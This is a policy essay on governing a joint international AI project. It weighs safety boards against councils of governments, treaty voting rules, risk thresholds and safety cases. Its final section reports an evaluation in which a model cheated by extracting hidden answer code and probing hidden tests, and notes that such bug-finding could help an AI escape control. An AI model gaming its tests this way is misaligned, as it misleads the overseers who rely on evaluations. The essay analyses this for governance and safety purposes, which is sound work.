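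A government might also want to stop a run that a safety board had correctly approved. A safe model could still put many of that government's citizens out of work, or give the host country a military advantage. A board confined to technical safety would have to ignore such objections, which is a strong reason to give governments a right to refuse. It doesn't follow that governments should also be able to approve a run that the board has refused, because the argument from consent mostly supports the right to refuse.

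The best historical evidence on what states will accept comes from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) recount that the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but chose a joint project largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they couldn't build one, and negotiated for the best terms available.

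The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed at least some European votes. On some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members hadn't agreed within 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but couldn't stop it permanently if the other three countries supported it. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. The allies had also secured a promise to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

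So states will sometimes join a project they can't stop. The Europeans joined one with a right to delay and the prospect of better terms later. But they had few alternatives, and a bad satellite launch would have wasted money without endangering their populations. Allies might demand more from an AI project, and might get it. As MacAskill and Hadshar point out, the United States depends on the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC to make advanced chips, whereas it didn't need foreign technology for satellites.

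Copying the 60-day rule would be risky because it makes approval easier merely because time has passed. Governments worried about a training run would have two months to persuade the others, even if the tests that could settle the matter took three months.

### A refusal is also foreign policy

In the earlier example, the host and its rival each preferred to stop if the other did. Suppose instead that the rival gains 1 unit by going ahead alone, gets 0 if both stop and loses 1 if both go ahead. If a board is certain to refuse the host's run, the rival will go ahead and gain 1. A council could instead offer to block the run only as long as the rival holds off. The rival would then get 0 by stopping and lose 1 by going ahead, so it would stop.

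The offer is believable because the host would lose 3 by holding back while the rival went ahead, but only 1 by going ahead as well. It works only if each side can see what the other is doing and the council is willing to go ahead with a run it considers dangerous. If the rival doubts that willingness, or the two sides misread each other, both could run dangerous systems.

If the drafters wrote the same condition into a safety board's mandate, someone would still have to judge whether the rival had really stopped. Most of the evidence would come from intelligence services and diplomats, who work for governments. Experts on neural networks have no particular skill at judging whether a rival has stopped. A council could also offer the rival something other than a halt, such as access to the project's models, which a safety board would have no authority to promise.

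Blocking a model also has domestic costs. If the block puts the host country at a military disadvantage, its government may need to spend more on conventional defence. If the model would have earned money for the member states, their treasuries have to replace that revenue. A board could order the block but could do neither of these things. That is a reason for governments to take part in the decision, though they routinely manage the consequences of decisions made by others, including courts and central banks.

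### CFG's council of governments

CFG would have a Member Representative Board govern its proposed laboratory. Each participating country would nominate one political representative, whom the board would have to approve by supermajority. The European Commission might hold an additional seat and break ties. The board would appoint and, if necessary, replace the executive director, set the terms of membership, and approve significant decisions to scale up or distribute models. The laboratory's managers would run daily operations. Companies could advise but not vote.

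CFG argues against filling this board with scientists, industry leaders or staff from European institutions, because AI is becoming more political and the structure should reflect this openly. It says a "politically neutral face" would allow backdoor influence. For example, a government that wanted a run approved would have to vote for it on a council, but with an expert board it could call the member it had nominated, or hint that next year's budget depended on the decision, and the public would see only a technical judgement.

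This is a plausible worry, but CFG doesn't show that governments would interfere less if they had seats. It cites political interference in the US Environmental Protection Agency and the European Innovation Council to argue for keeping member countries out of daily operations. Those cases are some evidence that calling a body expert won't keep politicians away, but not that politicians become more careful once they control the decision. A minister on the council could still make private deals before the vote.

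CFG would weight votes partly by each country's investment and require a weighted supermajority for major decisions. How much weight investment gets could determine who has a veto. Suppose one of nine countries pays 40 percent of the costs and approval takes two thirds of the votes. If votes are proportional to investment, that country can block any major decision alone. If half of the votes are shared equally and the rest are proportional to investment, it has about 26 percent and needs an ally. CFG leaves both the formula and the exact threshold open.

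A government that often used its power to block might also lose it. To avoid problems like Russia's veto at the United Nations, CFG wants rules for disciplining members, ranging from suspended voting rights to expulsion, and gives "deliberate obstruction" of the laboratory's mission as a possible ground. But a government that voted against three training runs in a row because it thought them unsafe might look obstructive to the others, especially if they were in a hurry. The founding treaty would need to protect votes cast on safety grounds, but this is hard because a government can give a safety reason for almost any vote.

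### What if the experts propose nothing?

The independent experts on CFG's Scaling and Deployment Board would be outside the executive director's authority. They would help write a Safety and Security Framework and audit how well the laboratory followed it. The framework would require stronger precautions as models became more capable. For instance, if a model reached a certain level of skill in synthetic biology, the laboratory might have to monitor its use more closely and protect it better against theft. The council would give final approval to the framework.

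The board is supposed to be advisory, but CFG describes the council as approving scaling and dissemination decisions "proposed by the Scaling and Deployment Board". If the council can vote only on what the board proposes, the board's experts can block a training run by not proposing it. On a board of five that acts by majority, three members could do this without holding a vote or giving a reason. That would conflict with the design's aim of making political decisions visible.

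The phrase may describe only the usual procedure, in which case the executive director or a government could bring a run to the council without the experts. This reading fits better with CFG's statements that the board's recommendations are advisory and that "ultimate control" stays with the member countries. But CFG's account of the two boards doesn't settle the question. CFG also makes the experts and the director of security jointly responsible for ensuring that staff follow the framework each day, but doesn't say whether the experts could halt a run that breached it.

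The founding governments could fix this with a short rule. It might require the experts to recommend for or against each run by a fixed date and to publish their reasons. It might also specify whether the council may proceed against their advice. Without such a rule, managers and governments would probably discover their disagreements about the experts' role while a run was waiting to start.

CFG's proposal includes a way for governments to bind themselves in advance. A second expert body, the Mission Alignment Board, would draft a Responsible Governance Plan listing extra checks that take effect once models pass certain thresholds. The council and the executive director would both have to approve it. This partly answers the commitment argument for a safety board, since governments could agree on stricter rules before a rival alarmed them. The more easily the council could later amend the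 plan, the weaker this answer would be.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought bases its design on the satellite organisation. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would receive 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", which agree not to train frontier models themselves. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Countries would have votes in proportion to their equity, but companies and individuals wouldn't have votes.

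Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, however little equity they held. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, for example, could do so together. The United States could block one alone, because the others would have at most 48 percent of the votes.

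Forethought's list of major decisions includes deployment, releasing a model's weights, choosing the company that builds the system and amending the treaty, but not individual training runs. On a plain reading, the United States could approve the run with ten times the computing power even if every other member objected. The project would have to follow a scaling policy agreed by a supermajority, so the allies' influence over training would depend on what they managed to put in that policy. A policy that forbade scaling until a model passed specified tests would give them some protection, but one that only required the project to "manage risks appropriately" would give them very little. Forethought doesn't say whether training could begin before members had agreed on a policy.

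The same gap affects training outside the project. Members could train models above 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval, and under oversight to check that they weren't giving the model the ability to automate much of AI research. The list of major decisions doesn't include approving these runs either, so the United States alone could apparently give an American company permission.

Even the allies' block on deployment is less secure than it looks. The voting clause in Forethought's draft treaty omits the founders' condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. The eight other founders have 15 percent of the equity, so under that clause they couldn't block anything without help from countries that joined later.

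They might not be able to block anything even with that help. Forethought's summary gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, but its voting table and draft treaty give the country 52 percent of the equity. If companies buy all of the 23 percent on offer as non-voting equity, the American share of the votes is 52/77, or 67.5 percent, just over two thirds. In *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the note, Forethought defends the size of the American share in a footnote to the 52 percent figure but doesn't explain how to count non-voting equity.

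| Rule for deployment | Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders | 100% | 52% | The US; any four founders; any group with over a third of votes |
| Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders | 77% | 67.5% | The US; any four founders |
| Two thirds of votes only | 100% | 52% | The US; any group with over a third of votes |
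| Two thirds of votes only | 77% | 67.5% | The US |

In the last case, the United States could deploy a model or amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. This could happen on the project's first day, before any company had invested, if unsold equity carries no votes. Other countries would then have to buy just over 1 percentage point of the unsold 23 percent to bring the American share of votes below two thirds. That figure assumes that the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes. This is doubtful, because only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board of governors. If the 10 percent carries no votes, the United States would start with 52/67 of the votes, or about 78 percent, and other countries would have to buy more than 11 points.

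Forethought probably did not intend any of this, since it writes that major decisions should place meaningful limits on American power. A drafter could repair the treaty by restoring the founders' condition and defining the voting shares. Forethought would also give the founders off switches and divide the model weights among them, in case the United States broke the agreement. But the allies' negotiators would need to read the voting clause at least as carefully as the headline percentages, and ask to add training runs to the list.

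### Delegates and national interests

The obvious objection to a council is that its members would vote for their countries' interests, of which safety is only one. CFG concedes that countries with much influence over the laboratory's funding might favour projects that helped their own industries, so it would confine countries to major strategic decisions. But training and deployment are major strategic decisions, and they would affect those industries too.

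If a run endangers every member but benefits only the host, the other eight members can outvote the host, but it could try to buy their support. Suppose the run is worth 8 units to the host and its expected loss is 5, for a net gain of 3. The other eight expect to lose 5 in total, so the run is a net loss of 2 for the group. If each country has one vote and a simple majority decides, the host needs four other votes. Those four members expect to lose 0.625 each, so the host can compensate them with datacentres or cheap access to models worth 2.5 units and still come out ahead. The remaining four members would bear the risk without compensation.

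A two-thirds rule would stop this deal, because compensating five members would cost the host 3.125, more than it would gain. The rule wouldn't stop a deal in which the host gained more than 3.125.

Supporters of state control can reply that governments would also bargain over an expert board, through its appointments and budget, and that voters can judge a bargain better when they can see it. Voters can see it only if the council publishes how each government voted, because otherwise any minister can claim to have been outvoted. CFG wants openness to be the default, with exceptions for security, but frontier training runs are the work governments would be most likely to keep secret.

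The treaty could require the council to publish the votes, the experts' recommendation and anything the host promised in return for votes, while withholding technical details. A Dutch voter could then ask why her government, shortly after winning a new datacentre, had supported a training run that the experts opposed. Voters in the four countries that lost the vote could read the same record, but they couldn't remove any of the governments that had made the deal.

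## The case for dividing the power

The arguments for a safety board and for a council of member states conflict less than they seem to, because both support a power to refuse. The commitment argument is a reason to have a board that can refuse a frightened government, and the consent argument is a reason to let governments refuse a training run they are paying for. Neither argument gives much support for letting one body go ahead with a run that the other has refused.

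A third view is therefore that the member states should set the limit on risk and a safety board should apply it. Suppose the limit is the 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe suggested earlier, and the board estimates a chance of 1 in 500 for the run with ten times the computing power. The board would block the run. The governments could still decide that the run was worth it, but they would have to openly accept a risk 20 times their own limit. This arrangement relies on experts estimating a risk without letting their own tolerance for it affect the estimate, which may be difficult.

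Forethought's draft treaty contains a small example of this division. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether the project had reached artificial general intelligence. The treaty would then require the members to replace its interim arrangements with permanent ones within five years, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Even this limited role for experts could be contentious, since a country that did well under the interim terms would prefer a late finding.

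Neither example settles what happens when the governments dislike the experts' answer.

### Four designs

Under joint approval, a run needs the consent of both the board and the governments. Under refusal with override, the board decides, but a large enough majority of governments can reverse its decision. Under halt with veto, the board can order a halt at once, and the governments can cancel it. Under an alarm system, the board can only warn the governments, who then decide.

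| Design | Who can stop a run | Who can restart it | If nobody reaches a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint approval | Either body | Both together | The run stays stopped |
| Refusal with override | The board | The board, or enough governments to override it | The run stays stopped |
| Halt with veto | The board | The board, or the governments by vetoing the halt | The halt stands, unless it expires without the governments' approval |
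| Alarm | The governments | The governments | The run continues |

In the earlier example, three of the board's five members and six of the nine governments favoured the run. If the board needs four votes to approve, it refuses, and the run can't go ahead under a system that requires both bodies to approve. If the governments can override the board, the run goes ahead when an override takes six votes but not when it takes seven. If they can veto a halt by simple majority, the six governments restart the run. Under an alarm system, the governments never stop it.

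Joint approval gives the most protection against a dangerous run, but it also blocks many safe ones. Under the invented error rates used earlier, a board that needs four votes approves 3 percent of dangerous runs and 53 percent of safe ones. If the council, judging independently, would approve 30 percent of dangerous runs and 80 percent of safe ones, the two together would approve about 1 percent of dangerous runs and 42 percent of safe ones. Joint approval could also delay restarts. If the board halts a run over a minor fault and the engineers fix it in a day, a government could withhold its consent to the restart until it got something else it wanted.

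Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from the United States and China would both have to give written approval, at the facility, before a medium-sized training run (between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations) could begin. They would check that the code used only techniques on a list kept by an international technical body, which could also refuse the run if it didn't get enough access to the data. Any of the three parties could therefore stop the run before it started. That may be tolerable in a treaty meant to prevent AI progress, but it would slow down a project trying to build AI.

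### When silence counts as consent

Joint approval can be faster if governments are presumed to agree unless they object. The European Central Bank (ECB) uses roughly this method to supervise banks. Its Supervisory Board drafts a decision, such as granting or withdrawing a banking licence, and sends it to the Governing Council, the ECB's highest decision-making body. The decision takes effect if the Council doesn't object within a set period (ECB Banking Supervision, *Decision-making*). The Council can't rewrite the draft, but it can send it back for reconsideration (Banco de España, *How decisions are taken*).

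In an AI project, this rule would favour whatever the experts had drafted, whether an approval or a refusal. The effect of an objection would depend on whether the run had already started. If the council objects to a refusal drafted before the run begins, the run stays stopped, because the project still has no approval and only the board can draft one. If the board drafts an order to halt a run already under way, and the order takes effect only once the time for objections has passed, an objection lets the run continue. The board would therefore have more power at a checkpoint than during a run. The rule's drafters could correct this by letting a halt take effect immediately, while the council considers it.

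Under a European Central Bank (2019) decision on delegation, cases that meet certain criteria go to delegated decision-makers, and the rest go to the Council through the non-objection procedure. An AI project could similarly leave small experiments to the board's staff. Otherwise, a council with dozens of drafts to review might let a dangerous approval through because nobody had read it.

The ECB's Council also sets interest rates, and a decision that is good for the banks might be bad for monetary policy. The ECB therefore holds strictly separate Council meetings on the two subjects, according to the Croatian National Bank's *How are supervisory decisions adopted under the Single Supervisory Mechanism?* (2020). Governments in a joint project could likewise keep safety votes apart from budget votes. This would make it a little harder to trade a vote on one for a vote on the other, though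 ministers could still agree to do so privately.

The ECB shows that the procedure is workable, but it offers little evidence of whether ministers would let a draft they disliked stand. Its Governing Council consists of central bankers, who may not take instructions from their governments.

### A rule that protects approvals, and its mirror image

States control mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters through the International Seabed Authority, which also consults experts first. Its Council considers an application to explore for minerals only after the Legal and Technical Commission makes a recommendation. But the rules in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) favour approval in several ways, especially for applicants who started before the new regime.

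The agreement treats an exploration plan from a registered "pioneer investor" as approved once the investor submits its documents and a certificate of compliance. Certain other early applicants pass the financial and technical test if their sponsoring state certifies that they have spent at least $30 million on research and exploration, a tenth of it on the area the plan covers. If the rest of the plan meets the rules, the Council must approve it. An approved plan lasts 15 years. The Council must grant extensions of up to five years to a contractor that has tried in good faith to comply but couldn't finish for reasons beyond its control.

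There were decent reasons for this. The early investors had spent their money before the rules existed, and a contractor with an exploration permit still needs further approval before commercial mining, so the Authority has another chance to refuse. A training run is different because some of the dangers arise during training or as soon as staff start using the model. A similar rule for AI would presume a laboratory was competent because it had already spent a lot on training, which is hardly evidence that its next model is safe.

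A voting rule can favour approval too. Suppose overturning an expert board's approval takes seven of the nine governments, but overturning its refusal takes only five. If a wrong approval is much worse than a wrong refusal, an AI project needs a rule that makes approvals easier to overturn than refusals.

Under a mirror-image arrangement, the board's refusal of a run might stand unless seven of the nine governments voted to reverse it within 60 days, and the run would stay stopped in the meantime. If the board approved a run, any four governments could block it within the same period. If the governments did nothing, the board's decision would stand.

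This rule blocks the run when the board opposes it and six governments favour it. It also makes vote-buying more expensive. In the earlier example, the host country would have to compensate six other members to override the board, which would cost more than the host stood to gain.

The drafters would need to specify whether overruling the board takes two thirds of all governments or two thirds of those voting. With nine members, the first means six votes, while the second could mean as few as four if three governments abstain. Abstaining would appeal strongly to ministers who didn't want to defend a dangerous run at home or offend the host by opposing it, and under the looser wording abstentions would make the board easier to overrule. Counting all members, present or not, avoids this problem.

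Protecting the board's refusals means that more of its mistakes will stand, since seven governments might rarely agree to overturn the refusal of a safe run. People who think a disaster would be hundreds of times worse than a delay should find this easier to accept than people who think it would be only a few times worse.

### When experts can only raise the alarm

Governments give up least under an alarm system, so they are probably most willing to accept one. The EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert does not block the model, but the Commission can then decide to investigate, and it can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

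The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a much longer record. Its inspectors check that states aren't diverting nuclear material from civil facilities to weapons, and report their findings to the director general. The Board of Governors, where member states vote, then decides whether a state has broken its obligations and whether to involve the UN Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has extensive means of detecting violations. Scher and colleagues cite its figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals on equipment and material. They also describe how it demanded a special inspection after receiving intelligence about North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. North Korea later withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its nuclear program despite UN sanctions.

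The division of labour between inspectors and governments is not to blame for this, because even inspectors with the legal power to order a halt could not have enforced one in North Korea. A joint project's governments would own the computers, so they would have a better chance of acting on a warning. But the case shows that dangerous activity can continue for years after an accurate warning, and in an AI project there might be only days to act.

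The main weakness of an alarm system is that the training run continues while the governments arrange a meeting. A simple improvement would be for each alarm to suspend the run for, say, 14 days unless the governments voted to lift the suspension sooner. This would give the board a temporary power to halt training, and give the developer a reason to want the governments to meet quickly. To discourage false alarms, the rules could require the board to publish its reasons afterwards, or require three of its five members to agree before it suspends a run.

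### Vetoing a restriction

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is designed to combine fast expert decisions with government control. It shows what can go wrong with a veto, although it doesn't create a joint project.

The technical body, led by a director-general, would handle the details. Above it, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In urgent cases, the director-general could change the limits on training, chip clusters or research for up to thirty days before needing the Council's approval (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

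Suppose that researchers publish a method that makes training three times as efficient. The same day, the director-general cuts the limit on training runs from 10²⁴ operations to about a third of that. Thirty days later, the limit goes back up unless both countries approve the cut. A country whose companies want to use the new method can therefore end the cut by withholding its approval for a month, without having to argue that the method is safe. The draft doesn't say whether the director-general could then impose the same cut again, or whether one country could veto it on the first day.

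Deadlock preserves the treaty's ban, but a fixed limit becomes less strict as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued for two years despite the treaty's restrictions on research, a training run just below the limit would produce a model that would have needed nine times as many operations at the start. The ban could therefore loosen considerably if the two countries failed to agree on any changes.

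The effect of a veto depends on the decision it cancels. If the technical body authorised an exception to the ban, perhaps for a large medical model, China could veto it and the model would not be built. If the technical body paused a medium-sized run in an American datacentre because the model had started to behave worryingly, the United States could veto the pause and the run would continue, even if China also wanted it stopped. China's inspector could have refused to approve the run at the start, but the draft doesn't give inspectors a second vote once training is under way.

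Inspections raise the same problem. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so on a plain reading the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run independent verification with their own intelligence services, and by requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with them.

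These problems would grow as the Council added members, because each new government could also cancel a restriction. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states might join, though they note that the agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent.

A veto that applied only to decisions loosening the rules would fix most of this. Either country could block an exception or a higher limit, but a pause or a lower limit would remain until both agreed to lift it. However, a mistaken restriction could then last for years with the support of a single government. Scher and colleagues similarly worry that overzealous officials might impose misguided restrictions for little benefit, and they see government review as a safeguard. The United States and China might also refuse to sign a treaty that let an international official restrict their companies indefinitely. A compromise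 could let emergency restrictions last six months instead of thirty days, unless both countries voted to end them sooner.

A veto over restrictions would do more damage in a joint project than in MIRI's treaty, because a joint project exists to carry out the largest training runs, which the treaty bans. If any government could veto a halt, and the project's board halted the run with ten times the computing power, the host country could restart it even if all eight other members objected.

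### If the governments override every hard case

An override that needs the votes of many governments is much safer than a veto that any one government can use. But if the governments reverse the board whenever they disagree with it, the board is advisory in practice, whatever its status under the treaty. Most training runs would probably be easy cases in which everyone agreed, so nine out of ten decisions could match the board's view without the board having changed any outcome.

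The more votes the council needs to override the board, the more often the board can block a run. If the council would otherwise decide by simple majority, a run needs the support of five of the nine governments. If six can override the board, its refusal matters only when exactly five governments favour the run. With four or fewer in favour, the council would have stopped the run anyway, and with six or more, the run goes ahead. If an override takes seven votes, the board's refusal matters when five or six governments are in favour.

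This may not be enough in a crisis. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the board has refused a run and each government has an independent 60 percent chance of favouring it in an ordinary year, but a 90 percent chance in the week after a rival announces a new model. The chance of an override is then as follows.

| Votes needed to override | Ordinary year | After a rival's announcement |
|---|---|---|
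| 5 of 9 | 73% | over 99% |
| 6 of 9 | 48% | 99% |
| 7 of 9 | 23% | 95% |
| 8 of 9 | 7% | 77% |
| 9 of 9 | 1% | 39% |

A seven-vote rule makes the board fairly strong in an ordinary year but almost powerless after the announcement, which is when governments need restraining, according to the commitment argument. At that point, only a unanimity rule keeps the chance of an override below half. Even this is probably optimistic, because allies share intelligence and tend to become alarmed together.

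Delay might work better than a higher threshold. The treaty could require a second vote 90 days after the first before an override took effect. By then the governments might have learned that the rival's model was less impressive than it looked, or that the rival was prepared to negotiate. But if the rival really were ahead, the host country would bear the loss of 3 units from the earlier example while it waited. Governments that expected this would probably insist on a shorter delay or an exception for emergencies, and the exception could easily become the usual way to override.

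Another possibility is to restrict the grounds for an override. The governments could accept a higher risk than their agreed limit, but they couldn't substitute their own estimate for the board's. To go ahead with the run that the board put at 1 in 500, they would have to publish a statement accepting a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe. This fits the third view well, since it leaves the facts to experts and the value judgement to governments. But publishing such a statement would embarrass ministers considerably, so they would have a strong reason to press the board for a lower estimate beforehand.

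The treaty could also limit each override to one training run, so that the project would still need the board's approval to deploy the resulting model. A cap on the number of overrides, such as two in five years, would protect less than it appears to, because the governments would save them for the runs they wanted most, and those might well be the most dangerous.

The board would sometimes refuse safe runs, so some overrides would be justified and the aim can't be to have none. A record without overrides also wouldn't prove that the board had real power, since its members might have been approving whatever they expected the governments to insist on. A refusal that at least five governments disliked but left in place would be better evidence.

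## Whether experts can judge that an AI system is safe to train or deploy

If governments set a limit on risk and a safety board applies it, someone has to estimate the risk of each training run. The case for letting experts decide is stronger the better they can estimate that risk. But if their estimates depend heavily on value judgements, governments have a better claim to make those judgements themselves.

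### Value judgements inside the estimate

Hastings-Woodhouse's distinction between assessing and managing risk comes from the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Congress requested the study amid disputes over substances such as asbestos and saccharin.

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report from the US National Research Council, found that even assessing a risk involves value judgements. For example, when scientists use tests of high doses of a chemical on rats to estimate what low doses do to people, several mathematical curves may fit the data equally well, and the choice between them can decide whether the chemical looks dangerous. The report's term for such choices is "risk assessment policy". An AI project would face a similar choice when it tested small models and extrapolated to one trained with ten times the computing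 power.

The committee recommended written guidelines that settle these choices in advance but allow exceptions for unusual evidence. Regulators then wouldn't have to argue about the same curve for every chemical, and companies could predict how regulators would treat them. In a joint AI project, the governments could approve such guidelines before anyone knew which run they would favor or disadvantage.

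The study offers limited support for a separate safety board. Its committee advised against moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies, because a separate body would respond more slowly to the agencies' needs and wouldn't know any more about the hazards. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges this but still wants a separate team to estimate AI risks, since she thinks geopolitical pressure could distort the estimates. These positions are compatible, because separation can protect honest estimates from pressure even though it can't make them accurate.

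### A number for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took seven years to settle its numerical safety goals. Its expert advisory committee asked for them in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, and drafted a trial set the next year. In the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), Nourbakhsh calls setting the criteria a "predominantly social and political" task. For example, the advisers gave slightly more weight to one accident that killed many people than to many smaller accidents that together killed the same number, a choice that reactor measurements could not settle.

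The commissioners then held workshops, invited public comment and tried out a revised version for two years. Under the final 1986 goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death for an average person living within a mile of a plant. A similar goal covers cancer. So experts drafted the numbers and political appointees adopted them, which is fairly close to what the third view proposes.

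However, the goals played a smaller part in licensing than this suggests. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, quotes the commission's instruction to use them generically and "not to make specific licensing decisions". The goals helped the staff judge whether the regulations were strict enough. The figure of one core meltdown in 10,000 years was a subsidiary benchmark, and whether a plant gave adequate protection depended on many other things, including its design, construction and maintenance. A joint AI project that approved or refused each run by comparing an estimate with 1 in 10,000 would rely on that number much more heavily than nuclear licensing did.

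The commission also left sabotage out of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. This seriously weakens the analogy, because many of the feared AI disasters involve an intelligent adversary, such as a terrorist using the model, a spy stealing it or the model itself hiding what it can do.

### No agreed number for AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article on discussions at the AI Action Summit. Participants in those discussions said it was difficult to set similar thresholds for frontier AI. Aircraft engineers can count how often parts fail over many flights, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes.

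AI companies have mostly avoided putting numbers on the risk they will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scores below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The companies have since published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still finds that some lack quantitative thresholds and clear authority to decide. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats its new models as highly capable in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and justifies releasing them on the grounds that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Two board members could both accept that standard even if one took it to mean a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and the other a 1 in a million chance.

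The companies' frameworks typically use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of skill, as in CFG's example of synthetic biology. A risk threshold would instead limit how much the model may raise the probability of an attack. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes risk thresholds as more principled but harder to use. Evaluators can test a capability directly, but the probability of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out and what else they need.

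Even a numerical threshold would leave open what to compare the risk with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers can compare the risk with its level at a fixed date, or count only the risk their own model adds to what already exists. If a rival had already released a model that helps amateurs make a toxin, the project's equally capable model would add very little risk, so it would pass on the second approach but might fail on the first. A government in a race would probably favour the second approach. If every developer used it, each could justify its own release by pointing to the others' while the total risk kept growing.

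Choosing the baseline is therefore at least as much a decision for governments as for experts. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds, but it remains unclear what they should be.

Expert judgement can be useful even when risk can't be quantified. Nourbakhsh recounts that regulators had judged standard American reactors safe enough for years before the first method for quantifying their safety appeared in 1975. They assumed the worst about hypothetical accidents and relied on several layers of protection, such as containment buildings and remote sites. An AI board could similarly insist on strong barriers around a model whose risk it couldn't calculate.

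But this method requires knowing what might go wrong. In 1956, the regulator's predecessor told Congress that public safety depended partly on recognising every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores most AI companies near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has yet identified.

### What a safety case can establish

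Several AI companies have adopted safety cases from industries such as nuclear power, where British regulators introduced them in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think AI researchers use the term without following enough of the method.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the finished model. The developer tests it, finds no unacceptable behaviour and concludes that it is safe to deploy. An aircraft's safety depends on engineers reducing particular dangers throughout its design, as well as on test flights. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to keep a record of how they address such dangers, from before training until they retire the model. It would include, for example, why they chose a training method that might make the model's reasoning harder to read.

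Hastings-Woodhouse's board would see a safety case before training begins, which meets part of this objection. But Feakins and colleagues also criticise proposals to split the safety case by stage, because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at another. A board that received a new document at each checkpoint could miss these effects. It would do better to follow one continuous record, with some of its staff working alongside the engineers.

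A safety case can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Some AI researchers suggest that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, noting that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were originally proposed as a replacement for safety cases. Still, a project whose engineers want approval needs somebody whose job is to argue against approval.

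Traditional safety engineering may not enable experts to judge whether an AI system is safe. Feakins and colleagues apply it to deceptive models and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but their case study builds on theoretical sketches. The study is more useful for organising an argument about deception than for gathering evidence that a particular model isn't deceptive.

### One model, three measurements

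The June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026) shows how much an assessment's result can depend on a choice made within it. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways.

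| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a joint project's rules forbade using any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the limit if cheating counted as failure, and well above it if cheating counted as success. The board would have to choose the scoring rule, and that choice would largely determine whether the project could use the model.

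Neither scoring rule is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much work the model can do without cheating. A board worried about the model escaping control might care more about what the model can achieve by any means, because finding a bug in the test is a skill that could help it escape. But copying an answer doesn't show that the model could have done a 100-hour task, so counting cheating as success probably overstates its ability. Discarding attempts that involve cheating avoids this choice, but it left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks.

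METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, but it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. So experts can reach a reasonable judgement even after their main measurement fails. But a government that had expected one number to compare with a limit would have to trust that judgement instead.

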